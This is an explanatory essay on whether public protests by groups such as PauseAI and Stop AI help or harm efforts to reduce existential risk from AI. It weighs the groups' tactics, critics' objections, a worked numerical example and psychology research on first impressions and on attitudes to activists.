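# Does public protest help or harm the effort to reduce existential risk from AI?

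## The AI protest groups and the ways a protest can help or harm a cause

Since 2023 a few small groups have held public protests against the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Their organisers believe such systems could kill everyone and want governments and companies to stop building them. Others who share that belief think protest is useless, or even harmful because it might discredit a serious warning. In their 2026 appeal *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes, two organisers who favour a public movement, write that doubt about its value is "somewhat common" among people who work on AI safety. As UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes, the field has traditionally worked from the inside, through laboratories, think tanks and government policy, and worry about its credibility has made it cautious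 about campaigning.

Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Several companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at nearly all mental work. The worry is that this could then lead to superintelligence, which would outdo everyone. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system would share human aims or stay under human control, and one that did neither might treat people as an obstacle. A pause is a temporary or conditional halt to training AI systems more capable than today's. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop, for at least six months, training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

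### The groups and their rules

PauseAI took its name from that letter. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and the letter's publisher has since become its largest single funder, according to Goldman (2026) in the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general systems, "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". A binding international treaty would eventually maintain the halt. Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest accepts a code of conduct that includes pledges to stay nonviolent and comply with all applicable laws. The organisers also ask members to be "extra careful to not look crazy", because outsiders often dismiss concern about AI risk as crazy.

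Da Rui and Fournes treat a protest as a way to show politicians how many voters care and how much. They borrow a scheme from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought a lasting movement needs four roles: citizens, reformers inside institutions, change agents who organise the citizens, and rebels who force an issue onto the agenda through defiance. They cast PauseAI as a change agent and want its protests to look mainstream.

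PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. She told the Future of Life Institute, in *Holly Elmore*, that it educates the public and officials and organises local groups and lobbying around a treaty to pause frontier development. Like PauseAI, it refuses to break the law. PauseAI once counted it among the national groups in its network, but publicly cut the tie in 2026 in a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI cited the principle that campaigners should not attack the character of the people who build AI. Several readers objected that a movement must be free to judge character. It is doubtful how much people outside these circles will notice the break. One commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the same appeal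 as posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that the two organisations will share a reputation as long as they share a name.

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had taken part in PauseAI, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they pushed for illegal civil disobedience. Stop AI's written proposal goes well beyond a pause, calling on governments to ban AGI permanently and destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4. They would start with any neural network whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic involved), roughly GPT-4's total. The proposal then sets a cap of 10^12, which is so low that Stop AI expects to need a gradual phase-out to keep infrastructure from collapsing.

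The same document contains the group's rules on tactics. Members barricade the entrances of AI companies and accept criminal records, reasoning that a record hardly matters if everyone is dead. They also promise never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does. The proposal predates the current leadership. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that five co-leaders, who say they are committed to nonviolence, now run it. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), written by an organiser shortly before a sit-in at the company's gate, argues that a small group could cause trouble for OpenAI and draw public attention at the same time. A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects such a blockade to persuade no bystanders and to turn the activists into a "doomsayer caricature".

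Two newer groups, Stop the AI Race and Pull the Plug, make different demands. Stop the AI Race, led by the activist Michael Trazzi, had marched past company offices in San Francisco by March 2026. After another march that July, Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported that the group wants an international agreement, including China, to temporarily halt the training of larger and more capable models while existing ones stay in use. Pull the Plug was founded in Britain at the end of 2025 by Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who was a story editor in the film industry. It wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI should develop, which would not by themselves stop AI development. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, in the AI policy newsletter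 Transformer, reported that Pull the Plug and PauseAI jointly organised a march in London in February 2026 that included artists, opponents of data centres and people afraid of extinction.

By the autumn the call for a halt had spread further. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the partners in a walkout across the United States on 20 October 2026, which included not only Stop the AI Race but also National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. People can now join an AI protest without believing in existential risk.

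### Lawful, disruptive and violent protest

In *When Are Social Protests Effective?* (2023), Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues reviewed research from psychology, sociology and political science. They sorted protests into three classes, based on whether the action breaks a society's accepted norms for expressing disagreement and whether it directly harms people or property. These classes correspond closely to three plainer terms.

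Lawful protest is a march, rally, picket or vigil that breaks no law and blocks nobody. Disruptive protest is nonviolent action that obstructs, interrupts or breaks the law, such as blocking a road or an office door. Shuman and colleagues also count strikes and sit-ins as disruptive. Violent protest directly harms people or property. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI all reject violence, so their dispute about tactics is over lawful versus disruptive protest.

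That line is harder to draw in practice. The London march of February 2026 briefly stopped traffic on a main road, yet few people would class it with a sit-in at a company gate. A hunger strike on a public pavement blocks nobody, but onlookers may still find it more extreme than either. Shuman and colleagues acknowledge that what people count as normal, or even as violent, depends partly on who is judging and who is protesting.

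They also define a radical flank as a group more radical than the main body of its movement in its tactics, its demands, or its beliefs and choice of words. Stop AI fits this definition in its tactics and demands. The dispute between PauseAI and PauseAI US is about choice of words. The radical flank effect is how much a movement's radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. Much of the research on this effect studies small violent groups alongside large peaceful ones, so it is an imperfect guide to the AI protest movement, whose radicals protest by sitting in doorways.

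### What "help" can mean

People who argue about whether protest works often have different results in mind. At least seven are worth keeping apart:

- **Awareness.** People learn that the issue and the demand exist. Stop AI gives this as the main purpose of its protests.
- **Salience**, or how much attention and importance people give an issue. Concern can be widespread and salience low. A volunteer with PauseAI Australia recalled, in the LessWrong discussion, a politician's aide who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, at a time when surveys showed four fifths of the public worried about its effects.
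- **Support for the cause**, meaning agreement with what the protesters want, whatever one thinks of them. It matters which demand a pollster asks about, since someone can favour a temporary pause and reject the destruction of existing models.
- **Support for the group**, meaning approval of the protesters or their organisation.
- **Recruitment** of members, volunteers and donors.
- **The behaviour of lawmakers.** Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told a PauseAI conference in Brussels that she agreed with the group but needed more public support. PauseAI UK obtained the signatures of 63 British politicians for an open letter, as *One year of PauseAI UK* records, though nobody can tell from the count whether protests played any part.
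- **The behaviour of companies and their staff.** The February marchers wanted chief executives to endorse a pause in public. Employees can resign, speak out or help in quieter ways. One participant in the debate over PauseAI US suggested that safety researchers inside companies could write papers for campaigners to show politicians, and that they would stop cooperating with a movement that promised to put them on trial.

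Backlash is a fall in support, caused by the protest itself, for either the cause or the group. Suppose protesters block the gate of an AI company for a morning. A viewer of the evening news learns for the first time that some people want to pause AI development, and she thinks they may have a point, but she also thinks the protesters are a nuisance. She now supports the cause more and the group less, so a pollster who asked her only about the protesters would count the protest as a failure.

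A protest's effect also depends on its audience. Shuman and colleagues distinguish people who are sympathetic to the change from people who resist it. They find that lawful protest tends to do best at drawing sympathisers into a movement, while disruptive protest sometimes does better at getting resistant people to accept a policy change. This is perhaps because resistant people mainly want the disruption to end, and will support a concession if the protesters seem ready to stop in return.

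This is a narrative review, in which the reviewers choose and arrange the studies, and they present the pattern as a hypothesis to test. Few of the studies measured both outcomes, and most took place in Western democracies. The categories are also broad. "Mobilisation" covers both approval of a protest and willingness to attend one, while "policy change" covers both public opinion and the laws governments passed, and a protest can affect one without affecting the other. The pattern is also harder to apply to AI because much of the public has barely begun to notice the issue and belongs to neither camp. Many viewers may first hear of existential risk from AI through a protest. The audience also includes lawmakers, the companies' employees, and people who already work on AI risk, whose own reputations may become tied to the marchers'.

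### Two senses of framing

Framing means stressing a particular aspect of a subject in a message or news report, which leads people to judge the subject by that aspect. The word has two uses in debates about protest.

One way a protest can help or harm its cause is through how journalists present the protesters. Goldman's article appeared in April 2026, after a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PauseAI and Stop AI both say he was never a member. The headline refers to "the anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack". Elmore had been on her way to a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and to meetings with members of Congress, but the article mentions these only as part of a story about an attack. By contrast, News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026), on a PauseAI UK march that November,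 consists almost entirely of the marchers' demands and the words on their placards. Shuman and colleagues cite research on the American civil rights movement in which outbreaks of violence made people more likely to see the issue as one of social control, or keeping order.

The other use concerns how campaigners present the risk. Da Rui and Fournes want to bring a "catastrophic risk frame" into the mainstream, with a pause as the answer. Stop AI's proposal covers mass unemployment, deepfakes and the theft of artists' work as well as extinction. At the London march in February, speakers also asked the crowd whether it trusted technology companies with its jobs, its data and its children. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI, and says the group keeps steering its message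 to politicians back to extinction. Marchers know that the extinction frame can sound far-fetched. "I know it sounds very crazy and very science fiction," one told a reporter at the November march before explaining how a superintelligence might end human life, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

Campaigners control how they frame their own message but have only limited influence over how the media frame a protest. A group can choose a careful message about extinction and find that the coverage is about protesters blocking a door.

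### What each kind of evidence can show

Randomised experiments provide the strongest evidence about cause and effect. A researcher randomly assigns people to read a report of a blockade, a report of a march or something unrelated, then asks them all the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the reports. But the experiments are less realistic than real protests, since participants read for a few minutes and answer at once, with no traffic jam, no weeks of repeated coverage and no friends to argue with. Psychological experiments on first impressions and tests of AI messages also provide strong evidence about cause and effect, but it is less direct evidence about protest because they usually don't include one.

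Natural experiments use a chance event in place of random assignment. For example, rain on the day of a protest may make it smaller in some towns than in others. Researchers can study real protests and real votes this way, but the conclusion holds only if the rain affected the votes solely through the protests. They can make that assumption plausible but can seldom prove it.

Surveys taken before and after a campaign measure how real audiences react to real disruption. They are weaker evidence of what caused a change in opinion, because other news during those weeks could also explain it. Interviewing the same people both times helps, since a new sample might hold different opinions to begin with, but other news could still explain the change. A single poll shows what people think on one date and cannot show what changed their views.

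Case studies provide the weakest evidence about cause, since nobody can rerun the history of a movement without its protests. They can show the order of events and the reasons the people involved gave for their actions. They are often the only evidence available on the conduct of lawmakers and company executives, because researchers can rarely run randomized experiments on them.

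## The arguments for and against protest about AI risk

Most people who argue over AI protests agree about AI itself but disagree about how the public, politicians and journalists will react to a march. Both sides argue mostly from analogy and personal experience, because the protests are too new and small to have produced much direct evidence.

### Why some campaigners turned to the public

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits people who worked on AI safety from inside institutions with helping to bring about President Biden's executive order on AI, a British government institute that tests advanced models, and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. By then, a network of political funds called Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman,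 had launched with more than $100 million to help candidates who favour the industry.

Campaigners conclude that insiders need voters' support. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, came to this view in a 2025 report on AI quoted by Transformer. The group described most advocacy on the subject as expert-driven, slow and cut off from the wider public, and argued that social movements could press companies and politicians for the caution people already want. The Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey of the British public gives some support to the claim that people want caution. In it, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. But people who want regulation may not welcome a protest about extinction. Social Change Lab also has a stake in the answer. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate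 Emergency Fund among the group's recent donors.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US made an early version of the argument in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. She distinguished an "inside game", which works within the system one wants to change, from an "outside game", which puts pressure on it, and thought AI safety had neglected the outside game. Her example was ARC, a nonprofit that was then testing AI models for dangerous abilities and depended on AI companies' goodwill for access. She thought that if the public were angry enough, the companies might beg ARC to test their models. Felix De Simone, organising director at PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned not to trust an industry or let it set the narrative. In his view, some safety advocates still divide AI companies into good and bad when all of them are in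 the same race.

A British member of PauseAI, replying to a critic on LessWrong, reported that politicians often answer lobbyists with "if this is important, where are the protests?" The member admitted this might not be the politicians' real reason for doing nothing. The member also described people close to power who privately accept the risk but would lose standing if they admitted it, and argued that every news article about a protest makes it easier for them to speak. Da Rui and Fournes compare such people to someone choosing a restaurant for a date, who won't be blamed if a packed restaurant turns out to be bad but takes a risk by choosing an empty one.

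Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which quickly changed public opinion about a trade that was deeply embedded in the economy. But Britain didn't ban the slave trade until twenty years after the abolition committee was founded in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years can't wait that long. People also remember abolition because it succeeded, so it isn't evidence of how often similar campaigns fail.

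### Borrowed style and borrowed distrust

The critic on LessWrong likes PauseAI's members and shares their goal, but wants them to "drastically change everything they're doing". The critic argues that activists in general damage works of art, block roads and lie about their opponents, so the public has come to expect bad faith from anyone who looks like an activist. The critic acknowledges that PauseAI does none of these things, but it has the slogans, the symbols that supporters add to their online names, and the pickets outside company offices. The critic therefore thinks onlookers will extend their distrust of activists to PauseAI, and then to the argument about AI. The critic expects PauseAI's approach to repel more people than it attracts, and would spend the money on almost anything else.

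The British member answered that PauseAI deliberately borrows from the look of Extinction Rebellion, because people then see at once what is going on and because it makes for better pictures. The member wrote that Britain has a large march most weeks, and that people's reactions mostly depend on whether they agree with it. Strangers, the member said, tend to find PauseAI naive or suspect that Elon Musk is behind it. The member offered to "seriously update" on evidence that people think the group evil merely for being activists, but when asked what their belief was based on, the critic said "entirely vibes".

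The member's evidence is anecdotal too, and it comes from a country where people are used to marches. I think another commenter made the most useful point in the same discussion. They argued that people judge activists first by their goals and will excuse nearly any method on their own side, so methods matter mainly to people who have no stake in the dispute.

That is less reassuring for AI, where many people have not yet taken a side, than for a cause like abortion, where most have.

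### First impressions

A more detailed objection concerns those people. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, posted on LessWrong in early 2025 by a writer known as Thane, argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all the first time. A failed attempt leaves the listener knowing more, and so harder to persuade the next time. Since most people have no opinion about existential risk from AI, whoever reaches them first has an advantage over anyone who tries later.

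Thane thinks a protest wastes the chance to make a good first impression. A flyer can link to a full explanation, but someone who passes a protest learns only that some people are angry about something strange. They can't tell whether experts agree with the protesters, so they judge by appearances, and an organised crowd with an unfamiliar grievance looks faintly threatening. AI companies could then encourage newspapers to associate the protesters with vandals, or even with the Unabomber, who killed people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. Thane fears that the impression of "those crazy fringe protestors" would linger and spoil later attempts at persuasion.

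In this account, protests are useful only once enough people privately share the concern. Suppose 20 people will demonstrate even if nobody joins them, another 30 will come once they have seen 20 in the street, and 100 more will come once they have seen 50. Each protest then brings out more people for the next. But if hardly anyone else privately shares the concern, the protests don't grow beyond the first 20 people. Thane believed that this was the situation in 2025 and wanted to begin with newspapers, podcasts and comedians.

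Elmore called the fear of backlash baseless and argued that big protests grow out of small ones. Other readers objected that some large protests, such as those against a new railway station in Stuttgart, seem to start without smaller ones first. Her defenders pointed out that southern Germany already had decades of environmental campaigning. One added that Germany had mass protests after the Fukushima nuclear accident, while other countries had almost none, because Germany had a movement ready to organise them. On this view, a small group is worth having even if it never grows by itself, because a future AI accident may suddenly give it a large audience.

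Elmore's own figures don't show accelerating growth. She said that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at roughly 25 to 40, although the group had added other cities. One sceptic replied that a movement that hasn't grown for many months is unlikely to start growing. The London march of February 2026 drew about 300 people by PauseAI's count, but the crowd was so mixed that we can't tell from the figure how many came because of extinction risk.

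A PauseAI volunteer who hands out flyers reported that people become much more interested once they hear that the flyer is about AI, that between a quarter and a half are open to the idea of existential risk, and that few of the rest argue against it. This is encouraging, but people who stop to talk to a volunteer are a friendlier sample than people who see a crowd on the news. The volunteer also suggested that someone put off by a protest may go on to join a more moderate group with the same aim, which Thane admitted not having considered. By the end of the exchange, Thane had softened to the position that it was unclear whether protests did more good than harm, and that PauseAI ought to find out.

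### Whether a movement can keep its purpose

Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI policy, objects to building a popular movement at all, with or without protests. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that extinction is too complicated a worry to draw large crowds, so organisers will have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality or the environment, and hold them together with simple demands.

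Simple demands are a problem because nobody yet knows which policies would make AI safe. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or limiting training to 10^25 operations, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Experts can revise a proposal quickly, but supporters who marched for it may see the revision as a betrayal. In his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, Leicht draws a comparison with the British campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy and could not transfer their support to another cause afterwards.

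A movement also cannot easily tell whether it is succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and use the count to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits. Some apparent victories might be harmful, for instance if a company stopped releasing its most advanced models but kept using them internally. Leicht expects that, because the movement cannot measure its progress, angrier and more tangible grievances will take over, and politicians will satisfy the crowd with laws that do nothing about existential risk. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that regulation passed for other reasons could even make extinction harder to prevent later.

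Elmore replies that campaigners don't have to write the law. Legislators will amend any proposal, so the public's job is to make its purpose clear, and "pause AI" is harder to misread than "regulate AI" or "align AI". Da Rui and Fournes add that PauseAI would drop the demand for a pause if something better came along. To keep national groups in line, they rely on a charter that every group must accept and a licence to use the name, which the central organisation can revoke. These rules may well work, but they don't control how legislators respond, and a senator could still answer a march about extinction with a bill about data centres.

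Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks that senator will act anyway. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports his view that Congress will pass something on AI, and that the groups that organise will decide what it contains. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, wants campaigners to use "side roads" such as worries about children and data centres. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who had joined the London march over present-day harms came to support the pause unprompted in a discussion at the end. This is the organisers' own account, however, and those people had just spent an afternoon marching with them. Someone who spent about a year at PauseAI thinking about the question concluded the opposite, and no longer believes in recruiting people whatever their concerns and expecting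 them to worry about extinction later.

Leicht would prefer narrow organisations that speak for one constituency, such as artists or workers. His model is Encode, a youth group that made progress by campaigning on AI-related child abuse material. But he doesn't claim the insiders have everything right. In April 2026 he told Transformer that there was a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution to it.

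### Guilt by association and fake grassroots

Leicht also fears for the credibility of the field's experts and the sincerity of its public support. His example of the latter is the 2025 vote in which 99 senators struck down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He argues that they did so because they believed ordinary voters opposed it. Politicians don't care much about the votes of 5,000 activists, but they treat the 5,000 as a sign of what millions think. If it emerges that a few wealthy donors paid to organise them, the activists are no longer a reliable sign, and opponents can dismiss even spontaneous concern as "astroturf", or fake grassroots. PauseAI campaigned against the ban, and Leicht thinks it escaped this charge only because the populist right, led by Steve Bannon, was so much louder.

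This objection is hard to reconcile with the idea that protesters look like cranks. A lawmaker could hardly dismiss the same march as both a lunatic fringe and a donor operation, though different lawmakers might. The objection also rests on a belief that campaigners share, that the public already favours caution. Social Change Lab and De Simone think the public needs organising, while Leicht thinks organising will spoil its support for caution.

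The danger to experts is that few people have ever heard an AI safety researcher, so the loudest person under that label will define it. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when the audience can tell them apart, which he thinks is unlikely when both have the same donors. Elmore answered a similar worry in 2023 with an example from animal advocacy. The Humane League attacked the meat company Tyson Foods on social media while the Good Food Institute celebrated Tyson's investment in cultivated meat, and neither group seemed to be harmed. In her experience, radical vegans make it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get a meeting. But a reader of her post found people less willing to listen to arguments about animal welfare after other vegans had sworn at them.

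Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report, told Transformer that the effect can be positive or negative, and that violence is especially likely to make it negative. As a positive example, she cites Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the group, and the group itself said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a prominent issue, and moderate groups then won policy changes on it.

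The man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house in April 2026 had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation. If Leicht is right, PauseAI will still get some of the blame. The reporter in Transformer draws nearly the opposite lesson, that organised politics gives frightened people an alternative to violence. A single attack can't establish either view. The same article describes a clearer case of a moderate group protecting itself. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he called burning down the laboratories a "proper reaction". He said he regretted the words.

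### Party politics

Elmore regarded partisanship as the greatest risk of public campaigning. She imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents then defending rapid AI development simply because he was against it. She thought campaigners could do little about this beyond building a broad coalition, and she expected AI to become a partisan issue whether or not they protested.

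One reader objected to that argument because politicisation comes in degrees, and even a small reduction would be worth having. In 2023 governments and companies were discussing extinction with surprising calm, and executives had signed a public statement about it. Nobody can know whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed if the protests had begun six months earlier, but it is reasonable to worry that they would not have.

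De Simone shares this worry. American climate politics split along party lines, and he wants to avoid the same outcome "at all costs", so PauseAI US keeps its message bipartisan and admits anyone who supports its proposals. So far, concern about AI has not become partisan. Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn helped to defeat the ban on state AI laws, while the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders has met two of the best-known writers on extinction from AI. A movement that drew most of its members from one side could still make the issue partisan.

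### A worked example

People can agree on what a protest did and still disagree about whether it helped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 1,000 people, 600 know about existential risk from AI and 400 have never heard of it. Half of the 600, or 300 people, support a pause. News coverage of a protest then informs 100 of the 400, and 40 of them decide to support a pause.

The coverage also reaches the 600 people who already knew about the risk. Each percentage point drop in support among them means six fewer supporters, so a fall of 6.7 points, from 50% to 43.3%, would cancel the whole gain. Even if their support doesn't fall, the same 100 people might have heard about the risk a year later without the protest, from a scientist on the evening news who would have won over 50 of them.

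| What happens | Supporters among the 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nobody informs the 100 | 300 |
| The protest informs them, and the 600 keep their views | 340 |
| The protest informs them, and support among the 600 falls by 6.7 points | 300 |
| There is no protest, and the scientist informs them later | 350 |

The protest produced 10 fewer supporters than the scientist would have. But a pollster who interviewed all 1,000 people just before and just after the protest would have found that support rose from 30% to 34%, and would probably have called the protest a success.

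The scientist might never have appeared. If *r* is the chance that she would have reached the 100, she would have won 50 × *r* supporters on average, against the protest's 40, so the protest wins more whenever *r* is below 80%. If *r* is 50%, the protest leads by 15 supporters, and a fall of 2.5 points in support among the 600 would erase that lead. She might also appear after the protest. If the first impression has faded by then, she can still bring the total to 50, and the protest has done no harm. Otherwise, the total stays at 40.

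The dispute depends on what would have happened without the protests. Members of parliament could realistically have been introduced to the issue more calmly. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred of them to back AI safety measures publicly. It is much less clear who else would have reached the general public, or whether they would have done so in time. The other objections depend on similar guesses. Leicht's fear of capture matters less if populist anger was going to shape AI law anyway, and Elmore's nightmare matters less if the parties were already going to divide over AI.

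Counting supporters also leaves out how much they care. Some of the original 300 may write to a politician for the first time because they saw that others were worried. Based on personal interviews, one PauseAI volunteer thinks five to ten personal letters can be enough to sway a legislator on a new issue. If that is even roughly true, a protest could matter a good deal without changing anyone's mind about AI.

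### Five claims to test

Much of the disagreement comes down to five claims that researchers can test, at least in part:

1. Protest lowers support for the cause. Experiments have found such falls after extreme protests for other causes, but the claim here also has to hold for lawful marches about AI. A fall in support for the group alone would not confirm it.
2. First impressions persist. People who first learn of existential risk from AI through a protest should remain harder to persuade after they hear a calm explanation than people who heard only the explanation. A bad reaction that fades within a week would not do the damage Thane fears.
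3. Radicals taint moderates. A blockade by Stop AI should lower support for PauseAI, or for researchers who have never protested. If Leicht is right, the fall should be largest among people who can't tell the groups apart. A rise would favour Elmore and Rogers.
4. Small protests raise salience. A few dozen people outside an office should get enough coverage for more of the public to think about AI and rank it as important. If the coverage reaches only people who already follow the subject, the main benefit in the worked example disappears.
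5. Elites respond. Lawmakers, executives or company staff should do something after a protest that they would not have done without it. This is the hardest claim to test, because politicians can praise a movement without acting on its demands, and may act for reasons they never disclose.

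## Psychological experiments on whether first impressions last

Thane's case against protest depends on how long a first impression lasts. Psychologists have studied this kind of question since the 1940s, mostly using descriptions of imaginary people.

### Why early information can weigh more

The primacy effect is the tendency for people's judgements to depend more on what they learn first than on what they learn later. The best-known demonstration is in *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946) by the social psychologist Solomon Asch. He read students a list of words describing someone: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Other students heard the same words in the opposite order. The first group tended to picture an able person with some faults, while the second pictured someone whose faults got in the way of their abilities.

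Asch thought the early words changed the meaning of the later ones. "Critical" suggests good judgement in someone we already think is intelligent, but fault-finding in someone we already think is envious and stubborn. If the same happens with protests, a person who already associates AI extinction with shouting cranks will interpret a professor's warning differently from someone new to the idea.

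The other main explanation is that people may pay less attention as a list goes on. The psychologist Norman Anderson favoured this view, and in experiments in the 1960s he found that the advantage of the early words shrank or vanished when participants had to remember all of them. If he is right, that would be better for campaigners, who would only need to get people to listen properly the second time.

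Asch's students heard the whole list within seconds and had no other information. His result shows that order can matter, but not whether it would still matter two weeks later or for a subject that people keep hearing about.

### Undoing a bad first impression

*Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (Mann and Ferguson, 2015) reports seven experiments on whether new facts can reverse a gut reaction to a stranger. Psychologists call such a reaction an implicit evaluation and infer it indirectly rather than by asking. In one task, participants briefly see a photograph of the person, then rate how pleasant an unfamiliar symbol looks. Those who dislike the person tend to rate the symbol as less pleasant. Earlier research had suggested that these reactions change more slowly than the opinions people state, so they are a hard test of whether first impressions can be undone.

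Participants read that a man named Francis West had broken into his neighbours' homes, caused damage and carried off precious things. Then they learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children. Their implicit evaluations of him reversed.

Mann and Ferguson gave some participants equally good news about West that had no bearing on the break-ins. It didn't produce the same reversal, which suggests that his heroism did not simply outweigh the burglary. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that revision was "considerably weaker" when people did not reinterpret what they had learned before. People also had to think about the new information, and the reversal did not appear when a second task took up most of their attention. When it did appear, it lasted at least three days.

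Keller Center's *How Does Reinterpretation Influence Our First Impressions?*, written for estate agents, applies the finding to houses. If a feature puts a buyer off, it may help for the seller to show how it could be an advantage, instead of only pointing out the house's other good points.

The equivalent for a protest would be a fact that changes how people interpret it. A passer-by who thought "only cranks believe this" might later learn that executives of AI companies signed a public statement about extinction. The marchers would then look less like cranks and more like people who took the statement seriously. Learning that PauseAI's code of conduct commits marchers to obeying the law may be reassuring, but someone who thought they were deluded could still think so.

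Part of a first impression may remain even after someone's overall opinion has reversed. *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors* (Korkmaz and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports two experiments on reactions to a person who had harmed someone in order to save someone else. Reinterpreting the harm turned participants' implicit evaluations positive, but they still associated the person with threat. This bears on Thane's worry that protesters look threatening, because a bystander could come to think well of the marchers and still feel uneasy about going near them.

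Denials are weaker than reinterpretations, because people must discard a claim without getting a new way to understand it. *Did he or didn't he?* tested whether people can do this. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, supposedly supplied by four acquaintances. For some participants, the thirteenth statement was a damaging claim, which a later statement retracted. The evidence that the retracted claim kept affecting their opinion of John was mixed. PauseAI is in a similar position when it says that the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home was never a member. Some readers will drop the association and others may not, and these results don't give us much confidence about the proportions.

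Researchers also disagree about whether bad impressions are harder to shift than good ones. *Investigating memory for faces based on emotional contextual information* cites earlier work suggesting that they are, at least for implicit impressions. But *Neurocomputational mechanisms of biased impression formation in lonely individuals* found the reverse in a game where about 35 people decided whether to take advice from two advisers, one honest and one not. Each player dealt with each adviser 24 times, and then the advisers changed their behaviour. Players soon began to trust the adviser who had become honest, yet they kept following the one who had stopped being honest. (Trust in that adviser did fall a little, and in so small a sample the fall could be real.)

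Bad first impressions may be easier to overcome in the game than in life, since players had to keep dealing with an adviser they distrusted, while someone who dislikes a protest can walk away. There is also some doubt about whether first impressions pull later ones towards them at all. *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating* reports that the main distortion in daily life is contrast, in which people judge new information by how far it departs from their old impression and so overstate the difference. If that happened after a protest, a calm scientist might seem more reasonable to someone who had just seen people shouting. This is not a sound basis for planning a campaign, but it is the opposite of what Thane predicts.

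### Disliking the messenger

People can also have an impression of activists before they meet any. PauseAI's critic on LessWrong had no evidence that distrust of activists would extend to the group, although there is some. Nadia Bashir and colleagues published five studies on this in 2013. According to Faunalytics' summary, *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, negative stereotypes of environmentalists and feminists made participants less willing to associate with them or adopt the behaviour they promoted.

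The researchers first asked Americans what typical activists are like. "Treehugger" and "hippie" were the most common descriptions of environmentalists, according to Grist. In a later experiment, participants all read the same article, which urged people to live more sustainably because of climate change, but the description of its writer varied. One described a "typical" environmentalist who held rallies outside chemical laboratories, another described an "atypical" one who organised social events to raise money for local environmental groups, and a third didn't mention activism. Participants then answered questions about how motivated they were to adopt environmentally friendly habits.

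People who thought a typical environmentalist had written the article were less motivated than people in either of the other groups, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*. Since everyone had read the same arguments, the difference came from what they thought of the writer. Pacific Standard's explanation is that people don't want others to associate them with environmentalists. The stereotype needn't be accurate to have this effect. Bashir told Lewis, a writer at the University of Toronto, that militancy and eccentricity "do not necessarily describe the actual personality traits possessed by activists".

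This is the best support in this literature for the LessWrong critic, and it involves lawful activity. A rally outside a laboratory is close to what PauseAI does. According to The Psychologist, the researchers warned that the people most active in promoting change may "inadvertently alienate members of the public".

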